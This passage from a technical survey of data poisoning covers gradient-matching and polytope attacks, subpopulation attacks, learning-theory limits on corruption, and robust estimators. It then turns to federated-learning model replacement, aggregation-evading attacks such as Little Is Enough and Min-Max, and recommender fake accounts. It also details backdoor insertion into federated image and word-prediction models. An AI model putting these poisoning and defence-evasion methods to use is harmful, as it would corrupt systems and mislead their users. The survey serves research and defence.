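If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, this is negative, and each step that fits the training data also moves the target towards the wrong label. The attacker can't insert the mislabelled target but can imitate its gradient. They take images from the class whose label they want the target to get, and alter them until their gradients, computed with the correct labels, add up to a vector $g_p$ that points the same way as $g_t$. The quantity to minimise is

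$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the objective is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths, which vary too much during training to be worth matching.

The attack probably survives training from scratch because the gradients it aligns cover the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision relies on the early layers staying as they are. The alignment may not last, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters and the victim's training passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the target's loss keeps falling if the alignment with the full training gradient stays positive and the steps are small enough. They don't prove that the alignment will stay positive, but they found that it did throughout the training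 of a poisoned ResNet-18. In a clean ResNet-18, it turned negative after the first phase.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and a pixel limit of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and under 4% for the feature-space attacks. The attacker has to allow for data augmentation, the random crops and flips that developers apply to training images. In one test these cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it rose back to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poison.

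Geiping and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 0.05% of the training images poisoned and a pixel limit of 8, the attack succeeded on 8 of 10 targets, with one ResNet-18 trained for each. It took less than four GPU-hours to prepare. In a harder test, they uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to a Google service that trains a model of undisclosed design, and raised the pixel limit to 32. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but came first in only one.

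A budget of 0.05% of ImageNet is about 640 images, all from a single class. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 images, so the attacker controls roughly half of the class. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked how much of a class one source might supply by searching Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names. For each class, the largest single source provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled 10% of an ImageNet class would control 0.01% of the dataset.

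### The same attacks under common conditions

Each of these attacks did well in the paper that introduced it, but the papers used different networks, training procedures and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. In those first reproductions, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%.

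- With a more common optimiser and data augmentation, feature collision fell to 51% and convex polytope to below 20%.
- Against a ResNet-18 instead of the older AlexNet, feature collision fell to 4%. (The convex polytope tests already used ResNet-18.)
- With a pixel limit of 8, feature collision fell to 7%, but convex polytope only to 80%.
- When the victim saw a mirror image of the target, the rates were 7% and 40%.

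The original transfer-learning tests had also used overlapping data for pretraining and retraining. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained on a different dataset, the success rate of feature collision dropped to 16%, while that of convex polytope rose to 100%.

They then built a benchmark with random targets and usually 100 trials per test. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8, and could poison 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 or 250 images in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

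| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer retrained, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer retrained, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer retrained, known network | TinyImageNet, last layer retrained, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
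| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

The appendix gives lower figures for feature collision and convex polytope on CIFAR-10 with a known network (16% and 24%), but the ranking is the same. Bullseye polytope was very effective when the attacker had the victim's feature extractor. Without it, no attack in the table got much above 10%. Gradient matching was the only attack to achieve much against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and its 26% is an average of 45% on the type of network used to craft the poison and 25% and 8% on two others. The gap between 44% and 32% on TinyImageNet may be due to chance, since each test had only 25 trials. Two clean-label backdoor attacks in the same benchmark never exceeded 10%.

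Which attack works best can depend on the size of the dataset, even when the poisoned share stays at 1%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, the success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%.

### Easy and hard targets

These attacks are still the standard ones. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, uses feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as its representative clean-label attacks. The most useful update to the benchmark comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, who question the practice of averaging over random targets. They ran gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, with each of the nine other classes as the desired wrong label and 1% poison.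 The average success rate was 79%. However, 59% of the image–label combinations succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. (The average is not directly comparable with the benchmark's, partly because Xu and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of 200.)

A developer can partly predict which images are vulnerable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they labelled each test image correctly throughout training. Gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplane images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Some of this gap may not be due to the poison, because the clean model already gave the desired wrong label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations across all ten classes, and Xu and colleagues seem to have excluded these only from a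 later analysis. More poison did not eliminate the gap, since a budget of 5% raised success on ten hard targets only from 64% to 73%.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the network design and the training recipe, and replaced clean images, which is easier than adding new ones. Success below 50% under these conditions suggests that a real attacker with a fixed target could easily fail, though one who can choose among many targets could pick an easy one. The prediction method was unreliable on TinyImageNet, where the images with the highest scores were often easier to poison than those with the lowest. Xu and colleagues blame noisy scores caused by the small number of training images per class.

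### Attacks on a group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on a whole group of similar inputs, such as loan applicants of a certain age and occupation. The attacker doesn't need to know any particular input in advance, and the errors occur on ordinary inputs without a trigger. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between availability and targeted attacks.

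The attacker first defines the group, for example by choosing attributes or by clustering the data into sets of similar records. In the basic version, the attacker then adds records that resemble the group but carry the wrong label. For inputs that can be changed by small amounts, such as images, Jagielski and colleagues improve the added samples with influence functions and gradient methods.

Suppose a group makes up 200 of 10,000 training records, and the model classifies its members mainly by comparing them with each other. An attacker could outnumber the real records with slightly more than 200 mislabelled ones, or about 2% of the training set. If the model then got the whole group wrong and everyone else right as before, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2 percentage points. For a group of ten people, the attacker would need about a dozen records, and accuracy would fall by at most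 0.1 points. Smaller groups therefore take fewer records to attack and are harder to monitor through overall accuracy. Size isn't the only factor. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested many groups in Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, and found that they varied widely in vulnerability, even to the strongest available attacks.

Developers can look for subpopulation attacks by measuring accuracy separately for each group, but only for groups they have thought to define. Filtering the data may also fail. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, no defence against these attacks is possible. Defence is difficult because a model that works well for small groups has to learn from the few records it has about them, and a few consistent but false records can look just like records from a genuine minority.

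## How much corruption any learner can withstand

An attack that defeats one training method may fail against a better one, so attack experiments alone can't establish how much poison any method could withstand. Learning theorists look for limits that hold for every method. They usually work with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown rule labels inputs from an unknown distribution, and the learner must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on new inputs is below a target $\varepsilon$. The poison rate $\eta$ is the share of training samples that are poisoned.

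### Three models of the attacker

In 1985 Valiant introduced the malicious noise model, in which each training example independently has probability $\eta$ of falling under the control of an attacker, who may replace it with any input and any label. The attacker knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proposed the nasty noise model in 2002, with a stronger attacker who sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace. The number of replaced examples is random and averages $\eta n$ out of $n$. Huber contamination, which comes from robust statistics, has the weakest attacker of the three. The attacker commits in advance to a distribution $Q$ of poisoned samples, and each training example then comes independently from the mixture $(1-\eta)D + \eta Q$, where $D$ is the clean distribution.

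The practical difference between nasty and malicious noise is whether the attacker can remove clean data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a nasty attacker in effect deletes some examples of their choice and adds others, whereas a malicious attacker can only add. Someone who publishes web pages for a crawler to collect can't delete other people's pages, so malicious noise or Huber contamination fits them better. An insider who can edit the finished dataset is closer to the nasty attacker.

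Blanc and colleagues found that an attacker's ability to delete clean examples matters little if the learner must handle every possible input distribution, because deletion only produces another such distribution. They prove that any efficient learner with error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient learner with error of about $\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta$ under nasty noise. If the learner only has to handle one fixed distribution, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. However, the proof of this gap uses a class of rules, built from error-correcting codes, that Blanc and colleagues call artificial.

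In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) reserves "poisoning" for attackers with a fixed budget who choose their samples, and treats the coin-toss models as noise. The budget part of this distinction hardly matters in large datasets. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) proves that a malicious attacker almost always stays within a fixed budget slightly above $\eta$.

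### Making two worlds look the same

In 1993, Kearns and Li proved a limit on malicious noise that applies to almost any class of rules. Diochnos gives a simplified version of the argument:

1. Take two rules that agree on one input, $u$, and disagree on another, $v$. Let $u$ occur with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $v$ with probability $\varepsilon$. A learner that settles on the wrong label for $v$ then has error $\varepsilon$.
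2. Whenever the attacker gets a turn, they submit $v$ with the wrong label.
3. The learner sees $v$ with the correct label at rate $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and with the wrong label at rate $\eta$. These rates are equal when

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

4. At that point the data look the same whichever rule is true, and collecting more doesn't help. An attacker with a larger share can submit honest examples with the surplus.

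For a target error of 10%, the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are honest, made up of 900 copies of $u$ and 100 correctly labelled copies of $v$. The attacker adds the other 100, which are copies of $v$ with the opposite label. The learner sees 100 copies of $v$ with each label and cannot tell which are honest.

Since the attacker submits the same thing every time, the argument also covers Huber contamination. Reversing the argument shows that an attacker with share $\eta$ can force an error of $\eta/(1-\eta)$. With enough data, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples gets arbitrarily close to this error. Under nasty noise, the corresponding error is $2\eta$. For example, if $v$ makes up 200 of 1,000 examples, an attacker with a share of 10% can relabel half of them.

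The attacker's strength comes from concentrating the poison on $v$. Suppose they could change only the labels of examples that the coin picked. They could then mislabel only about 9% of the copies of $v$, and the majority would still be right. Diochnos shows that learning remains possible under this restriction at any $\eta$ below one half. Purely random label flips are easy to analyse, because a rule with true error $R$ disagrees with the flipped labels at the rate

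$$\eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

When a fraction $\eta = 0.3$ of the labels is flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 32%. The perfect rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2, and the number of examples that guarantees success grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, or about six in this case.

A learner can also withstand more corruption than the Kearns–Li limit allows by answering at random. If it tosses a coin whenever it sees $v$, its error is $\varepsilon/2$ in both worlds. The same argument then gives a limit of $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ for learners that may randomise, or 16.7% for a target error of 10%. This is probably why *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives that figure.

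Whether an efficient learner could achieve the halved error had been an open question since 1999. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs one, assuming the learner can call a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. The same learner reduces the error under nasty noise from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$. A different learner reduces it to $\eta$ if it also has a clean, unlabelled sample of inputs. Blanc also notes that the worst case depends on a single input that recurs many times, like $v$. If no input is that common, the random answers can be turned into a fixed rule with about the same error. All these improvements are constant factors, so the guaranteed error still grows in proportion to $\eta$.

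### Estimating an average in many dimensions

Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation. Theorists found faster methods for a simpler problem, estimating the mean of high-dimensional data when some points are poisoned. The problem matters for machine learning because each training step follows an average of gradients.

A single distant point can move the ordinary average any distance, as in the earlier class-mean example. The median of each coordinate is safer. If the clean values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, adding 1% poison moves the median by at most about 0.013. But the attacker can push every coordinate at once, and the total error then grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, reaching about 1.3 with 10,000 dimensions.

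Discarding distant points doesn't solve this. In 10,000 dimensions, clean points typically lie about 100 from the mean, because many small deviations add up. An attacker can place all the poisoned points at that distance in the same direction. None of them is unusually far away, but together they move the average by 1.

They do, however, raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) built a filter on this effect in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. If the poisoned points lie on average a distance $\Delta$ from the clean mean in some direction, they shift the overall mean by $\delta = \eta\Delta$ and add at least

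$$\eta(1-\eta)\Delta^2 = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\delta^2}{\eta}$$

to the variance in that direction. A small group can therefore move the mean far only by making the data much more spread out. The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the data and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could produce, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre in that direction, and remove points from the part of the tail that contains too many.
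4. Repeat with the remaining points.

The filter may remove some clean points, but when the excess variance is large, most of that excess comes from poisoned points, so the filter removes more poisoned points than clean ones. If the clean points follow a normal distribution with known covariance, scaled to variance 1 in every direction, the final error is at most a constant times $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ in any dimension. This holds even against an attacker who sees all the clean data, as long as $\eta$ is below a small constant and the number of samples grows with the dimension.

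Later versions assume only that the clean data has variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and guarantee an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$. No method can do much better under that assumption, for the same reason as in the Kearns–Li argument. A clean distribution could have a share $\eta$ of its points about $\sigma/\sqrt{\eta}$ from the rest, and the learner could not tell them from poison.

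SEVER, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2019, extends the filter to model training. It trains a model on all the data, computes each sample's gradient at the resulting parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. Samples with a large component in that direction get a high score. SEVER removes the highest scorers, retrains, and repeats until the variance looks normal. Because the pulls on the parameters cancel at the end of training, poison that makes up 1% of the samples can hold the model away from where the clean data would take it only if each poisoned sample pulls, on average, 99 times as hard as the average clean pull it opposes. (Spectral signatures, a method for finding backdoor samples, applies a similar test to a network's features.)

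If the clean gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, SEVER ends at parameters where the slope of the clean loss is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$. A slope this small generally means the model is nearly optimal if the training problem is convex, but not if the model is a neural network.

### When the attacker knows the test input

The limits so far concern average error, but an attacker who knows which input the model will face can direct all the allowed corruption at that input. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) formalised this case in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. In their setup, the attacker sees a randomly drawn test input, then changes the training data before the learner receives them. They prove that learning remains possible if the attacker's share of the training data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays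 constant, the attacker can push the error close to 100% for some classes of rules.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that if some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$. Here $\eta$ is the fraction of training examples the attacker can corrupt, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, $d$ is 3.

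An example with rare inputs shows where the factor $d$ comes from. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 50 rare inputs, each occurring ten times, and the class of rules allows any combination of labels for them. An attacker can replace ten examples, or 0.1% of the data, and knows which input the learner will be tested on. If that input is rare, the attacker replaces all ten of its examples, and the learner can only guess its label. Since 5% of test inputs are rare, the overall error is about 2.5%. An attacker who didn't know the test input could replace all the examples of only one of the 50 rare inputs, for an error of about 0.05%.

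Hanneke and colleagues match this limit, up to a constant, with a learner that splits the data into about $7\eta n$ groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 examples and $\eta = 0.1\%$, there are 70 models, and ten changed examples can affect at most ten of them. If 46 models would have voted correctly on clean data, at least 36 still do, which is a majority. Larger groups would make each model more accurate but leave fewer models to outvote the corrupted ones.

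The attacker can do more damage if no rule fits the clean data perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the attacker can then force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. If the best rule is wrong nearly half the time, the learner's error is then close to 100%. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. Without poison it is wrong half the time, and no learner could do better. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 of the 10,000 can nearly always reverse the majority. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time.

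Randomness prevents most of this damage. If the learner takes the majority of only 101 tosses chosen at random, the attacker's changes raise each toss's chance of showing the wrong face from 50% to 51%, and the learner is wrong about 58% of the time. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extend this to general classes of rules. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises, so small changes to the data have little effect on the choice. Its error exceeds that of the best rule by an amount of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no learner can do substantially better.

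An attacker who saw which 101 tosses the learner would use could change just those. Chornomaz and colleagues prevent this by having the learner draw one random threshold between 0 and 1 and predict heads if the sampling method would have done so with a probability above the threshold. Even an attacker who knows the threshold can lower that probability only from 50% to about 42%, which changes the prediction only if the threshold falls between the two.

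### Why the limits say little about deep networks

For a deep network, the VC dimension is generally at least comparable to the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a bound proportional to $d\eta$ is informative only if fewer than about one sample in a million is poisoned. The constants also make the bounds loose. Chornomaz and colleagues prove an upper bound of $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/d\eta)$ and a lower bound of $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$, so for $d\eta = 0.01$ the extra error could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

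The bounds must also hold for the least favourable data, such as a dataset dominated by two inputs. Real images and text are more varied, and networks trained on them may resist poison better than the bounds imply. But learners can be vulnerable even under natural assumptions about the data. Gao and colleagues studied linear classifiers on points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where most points lie close to any dividing plane. A targeted attacker needs to corrupt only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the training set, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions. In their experiments on real datasets, more accurate models such as convolutional networks tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, and two common forms of regularisation didn't help.

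This theory mostly does not cover backdoors, because it measures error on inputs from the clean distribution. Inputs with the attacker's trigger almost never occur there, so a model can meet every bound above and still contain a backdoor.

Some of the newer theory relies less on worst cases. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for any learner there is a single distribution on which the attack keeps succeeding at ever larger dataset sizes, so their lower bound doesn't require a new distribution for each size. The lethal dose conjecture replaces the VC dimension with the amount of clean data that a particular prediction needs. The power law of Halder and colleagues describes average damage.

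## Poisoning by participants in federated learning and recommender systems

Learning theory assumes that an attacker controls a given share of the training data. In some systems, an attacker can get a share by becoming a user. Phone keyboards are designed to learn from what their users type, and film sites from their users' ratings, so anyone who installs the app or opens an account contributes to training.

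In federated learning, the training data stay on the participants' devices. A server sends the current shared model to randomly selected participants, called clients. Each client briefly trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the shared model and starts another round. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri.

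In data poisoning, an attacker puts bad data on a device and lets the official software compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the software and sends any list of numbers as the update. Model poisoning is more powerful because bad data can produce only the updates that the training algorithm would compute from it. It is also harder, because the attacker has to take over the device.

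### Replacing the shared model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how far a single bad update can go. Suppose the server averages 100 clients equally. If $G$ is the shared model and $L_i$ is the model that client $i$ sends back, the new shared model is

$$G' = G + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(L_i - G)$$

An attacker who wants to change the shared model from $G$ to $X$ submits $G + 100(X-G)$, because averaging shrinks the change to a hundredth. Near the end of training, the honest clients' updates are small and roughly cancel, so the average comes out close to $X$. For example, if one parameter is 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.3, submitting 2.3 moves the average only to 2.003, but submitting 32 moves it to 2.3.

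Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method, called model replacement, to insert backdoors into an image classifier and a word predictor. The server's settings required a scaling factor of 100 in both. One backdoor made the classifier label cars as birds in unedited photographs if the wall behind them had vertical stripes. When one attacker took part in one round, the backdoor's accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% without harming the model's other predictions, then gradually declined as honest clients continued training. The same bad data without the scaling failed to insert the backdoor.

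Attackers who control several clients get more chances to submit malicious updates. In the word-prediction test, controlling 8 of about 80,000 participants was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed far more participants, but the paper gives two different figures: 400 in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results.

In the image tests, the attacker had an advantage because only the attacker held training images with the backdoor feature. If honest clients have similar images, the backdoor fades faster. The assumption that honest updates cancel out may also be wrong. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that these updates did not cancel out in its experiments, so it used an adjustable scaling factor instead of the full one. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling by 5 or 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly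 and reduced the model's accuracy.

### Limiting what one client can do

A server can easily spot an update a hundred times the normal size if it can see each client's update. But individual updates can leak private data, so many designs use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. The server then needs another way to limit update size, such as a cryptographic proof from each client that its update is small enough.

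The simplest limit is norm clipping. The server measures the length (norm) of each update $u$ and shrinks any that exceeds a maximum $M$:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \|u\|/M)}$$

In the one-parameter example, a maximum of 0.5 would let the attacker move the average by at most 0.005 per round. The attacker would need 60 rounds to get from 2.0 to 2.3, even if no honest client's update counteracted the change.

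In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested clipping, which limits the norm of each client's update, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, while honest clients could hold the same 7s with correct labels. The attacker knew the limit and trained within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped further. The attack also weakened when the attacker controlled less than 1% of the clients.

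Other defences replace the average. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across all clients. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Suppose seven honest clients propose changes of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 to a parameter, and three attackers each propose −100. The ordinary average is −29.3. The median is 0.85, and so is the trimmed mean if the server discards three values at each end. Without the attackers, both would be 1.0.

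Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. If there are $m$ clients and at most $c$ are compromised, the server finds the $m-c-2$ nearest neighbours of each update and adds up the squared distances to them. It then adopts only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the selected updates.

These rules can reduce accuracy even without an attack, because clients' data differ and an unusual update may come from an honest client. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached 46.9%, probably because it keeps just one client's update in each round.

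### Attacks that stay within the limits

In the ten-client example, the attackers could propose 0.7 instead of −100. The median and the trimmed mean would still be 0.85, and no value would be outside the honest range. An attack called Little Is Enough applies this idea to every parameter. It starts from the average honest update and shifts each parameter by a small multiple of its standard deviation. Each shift looks normal, but thousands of them in a harmful direction have a large combined effect.

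Krum is especially vulnerable to such attacks when the model has many parameters. If honest updates are spread out like the clean points in the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, each is about 100 from their mean but about 141 from the others. Attackers can submit identical updates 90 from the mean, and these will still be closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other. Krum will choose the attackers' update and shift the model by the full 90.

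Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated exploiting this weakness as an optimisation problem. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may behave arbitrarily.) In each round, their attack estimates which way honest training would move the model, then searches for updates that push it as far as possible the other way without the server's rule excluding them. On MNIST digits with the Krum rule, this raised the error rate from 11% to 75%. Ordinary data poisoning had limited success against the same rules.

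Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) strengthened the approach in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. Their attack starts from the average honest update $\bar u$, picks a harmful direction $\omega$ suited to the data, and finds the largest step $\gamma$ that passes. In the Min-Max version, which does not require the attacker to know the server's rule, the condition is

$$\max_i \|\bar u + \gamma\omega - u_i\| \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\|u_i-u_j\|$$

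The distance between the malicious update and any honest update must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. Min-Sum, a related attack, instead limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest ones.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum as representative attacks, but *FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning even without a defence. In that setting, clients train for many steps before sending their updates, and the permitted $\gamma$ was too small for the malicious updates to outweigh the honest ones. A defence tested only against these attacks may therefore not have been tested against a strong one.

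### How many clients an attacker could control

Earlier papers on availability attacks in federated learning typically assumed 50 to 100 clients, with 20% to 50% of them compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for systems that run on phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify devices at about $25 each, rent a very large network of hacked ones, or compromise a popular app. Someone with that much access could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

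At these shares, no attack tested reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point if the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. The attacks included new ones developed for the study, which trained the model in reverse to increase its loss. Clipping did about as well as the more complicated rules. In a test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with clipping.

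Their claim that plain averaging is also highly robust has weaker support. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they report in the introduction that data poisoning lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points and model poisoning by 10, but the figures in the results section are about 5 and 2. They also use the best accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker ruins late in training still scores well. Sampling clients protected the model partly because the simulation was small. With 34,000 clients, 0.01% is three or four attackers, and a round with 50 clients includes one of them about 0.5% of the time. In a system that selects 5,000 clients per round, the same share would put an attacker in about 40% of rounds. Without clipping, one huge update is enough to destroy the model, so a large system needs at least that defence.

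Data poisoning is easier to contain than model poisoning. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, honest clients had about 20 to 50 examples each, while the strongest attacks used 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples per compromised client. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the damage was negligible when the poisoned set was limited to 1,000 times the size of an honest one, even with 1% of clients compromised and the server using plain averaging. The official software can enforce such a limit because data poisoners leave it intact.

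Federated learning among a few institutions, such as banks or hospitals, is different because every institution takes part in every round. Data poisoning by a small share of their customers had no effect in the experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning in this setting because the institutions have contracts and professionally maintained software, but they did not test this. One dishonest or hacked institution out of ten would be a much larger share of the participants than any single phone user could be.

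These results don't cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, citing *Attack of the Tails* (2020). That attack uses rare inputs, which few honest clients have, so honest training does little to correct the model's behaviour on them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their backdoors based on common sentences faded faster. By contrast, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correct examples of the attacked inputs, and clipping worked well. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both reassuring papers, so they are not fully independent. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as effective but less realistic than repeated small updates, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear over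 time.

### Bad data that imitate a bad update

The difference in power between data and model poisoning partly reflects how researchers test them. Data poisoners usually prepare their samples before training, while model poisoners can react to every round. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) gave both kinds of attacker the same opportunities. Its attacker sees the model's parameters at every training step and adds new poison to each batch, but does not see the clean examples in that batch.

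The attacker first calculates a malicious gradient $g_{\text{atk}}$, for instance with Little Is Enough, and then searches for images and labels $S$ that produce nearly the same one:

$$\min_{S} \; \big\| g(S) - g_{\text{atk}} \big\|^2$$

Similar methods can reconstruct private training photos from the gradients that a client reports. A matching image certainly exists in that case, because a real photo produced the gradient. In poisoning, there may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants, because a small colour image consists of only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than most networks have parameters.

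Bouaziz and colleagues tested malicious gradients and poisoned images on CIFAR-10. When malicious gradients sent directly made up only 1% of each batch, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Poisoned images at the same 1% caused training to collapse in three of four runs. The defense Multi-Krum didn't reliably help. Even when it was set to tolerate 10% poison, 5% caused a drastic loss of accuracy.

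The result depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The collapses happened with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step, 1% poison reduced the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%, and 20% poison reduced it to 62.1%. With 20% poison, training also took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, instead of 4. The poisoned images could be any valid pixels with any label, and the attack weakened when they had to stay close to real photos.

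Bad data can therefore sometimes do as much harm as a bad update. One-off poisoning of deep networks had not done that much harm. But an attacker who can read the parameters on a phone in every round has probably broken into the software, and can send a bad update directly. The attack would matter more for a project that publishes its model throughout training and accepts data from outsiders.

### Fake accounts in recommender systems

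A recommender system can't keep its parameters safe from its users' data either, and opening an account is much cheaper than taking over a phone. Many recommenders use matrix factorisation. They give each user $u$ a short list of numbers $x_u$ that describes their tastes, and each item $i$ a matching list $y_i$. The predicted rating is the product $x_u \cdot y_i$. Training finds the lists that best fit the known ratings $r_{ui}$:

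$$\min_{x,\,y} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \big(r_{ui} - x_u\cdot y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\Big)$$

The second part keeps the numbers small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An attacker promotes a film by opening accounts and giving it the top rating from each one. The attacker also uses the accounts to rate other films, called filler items. These ratings make the accounts look normal and determine the tastes the system assigns to them.

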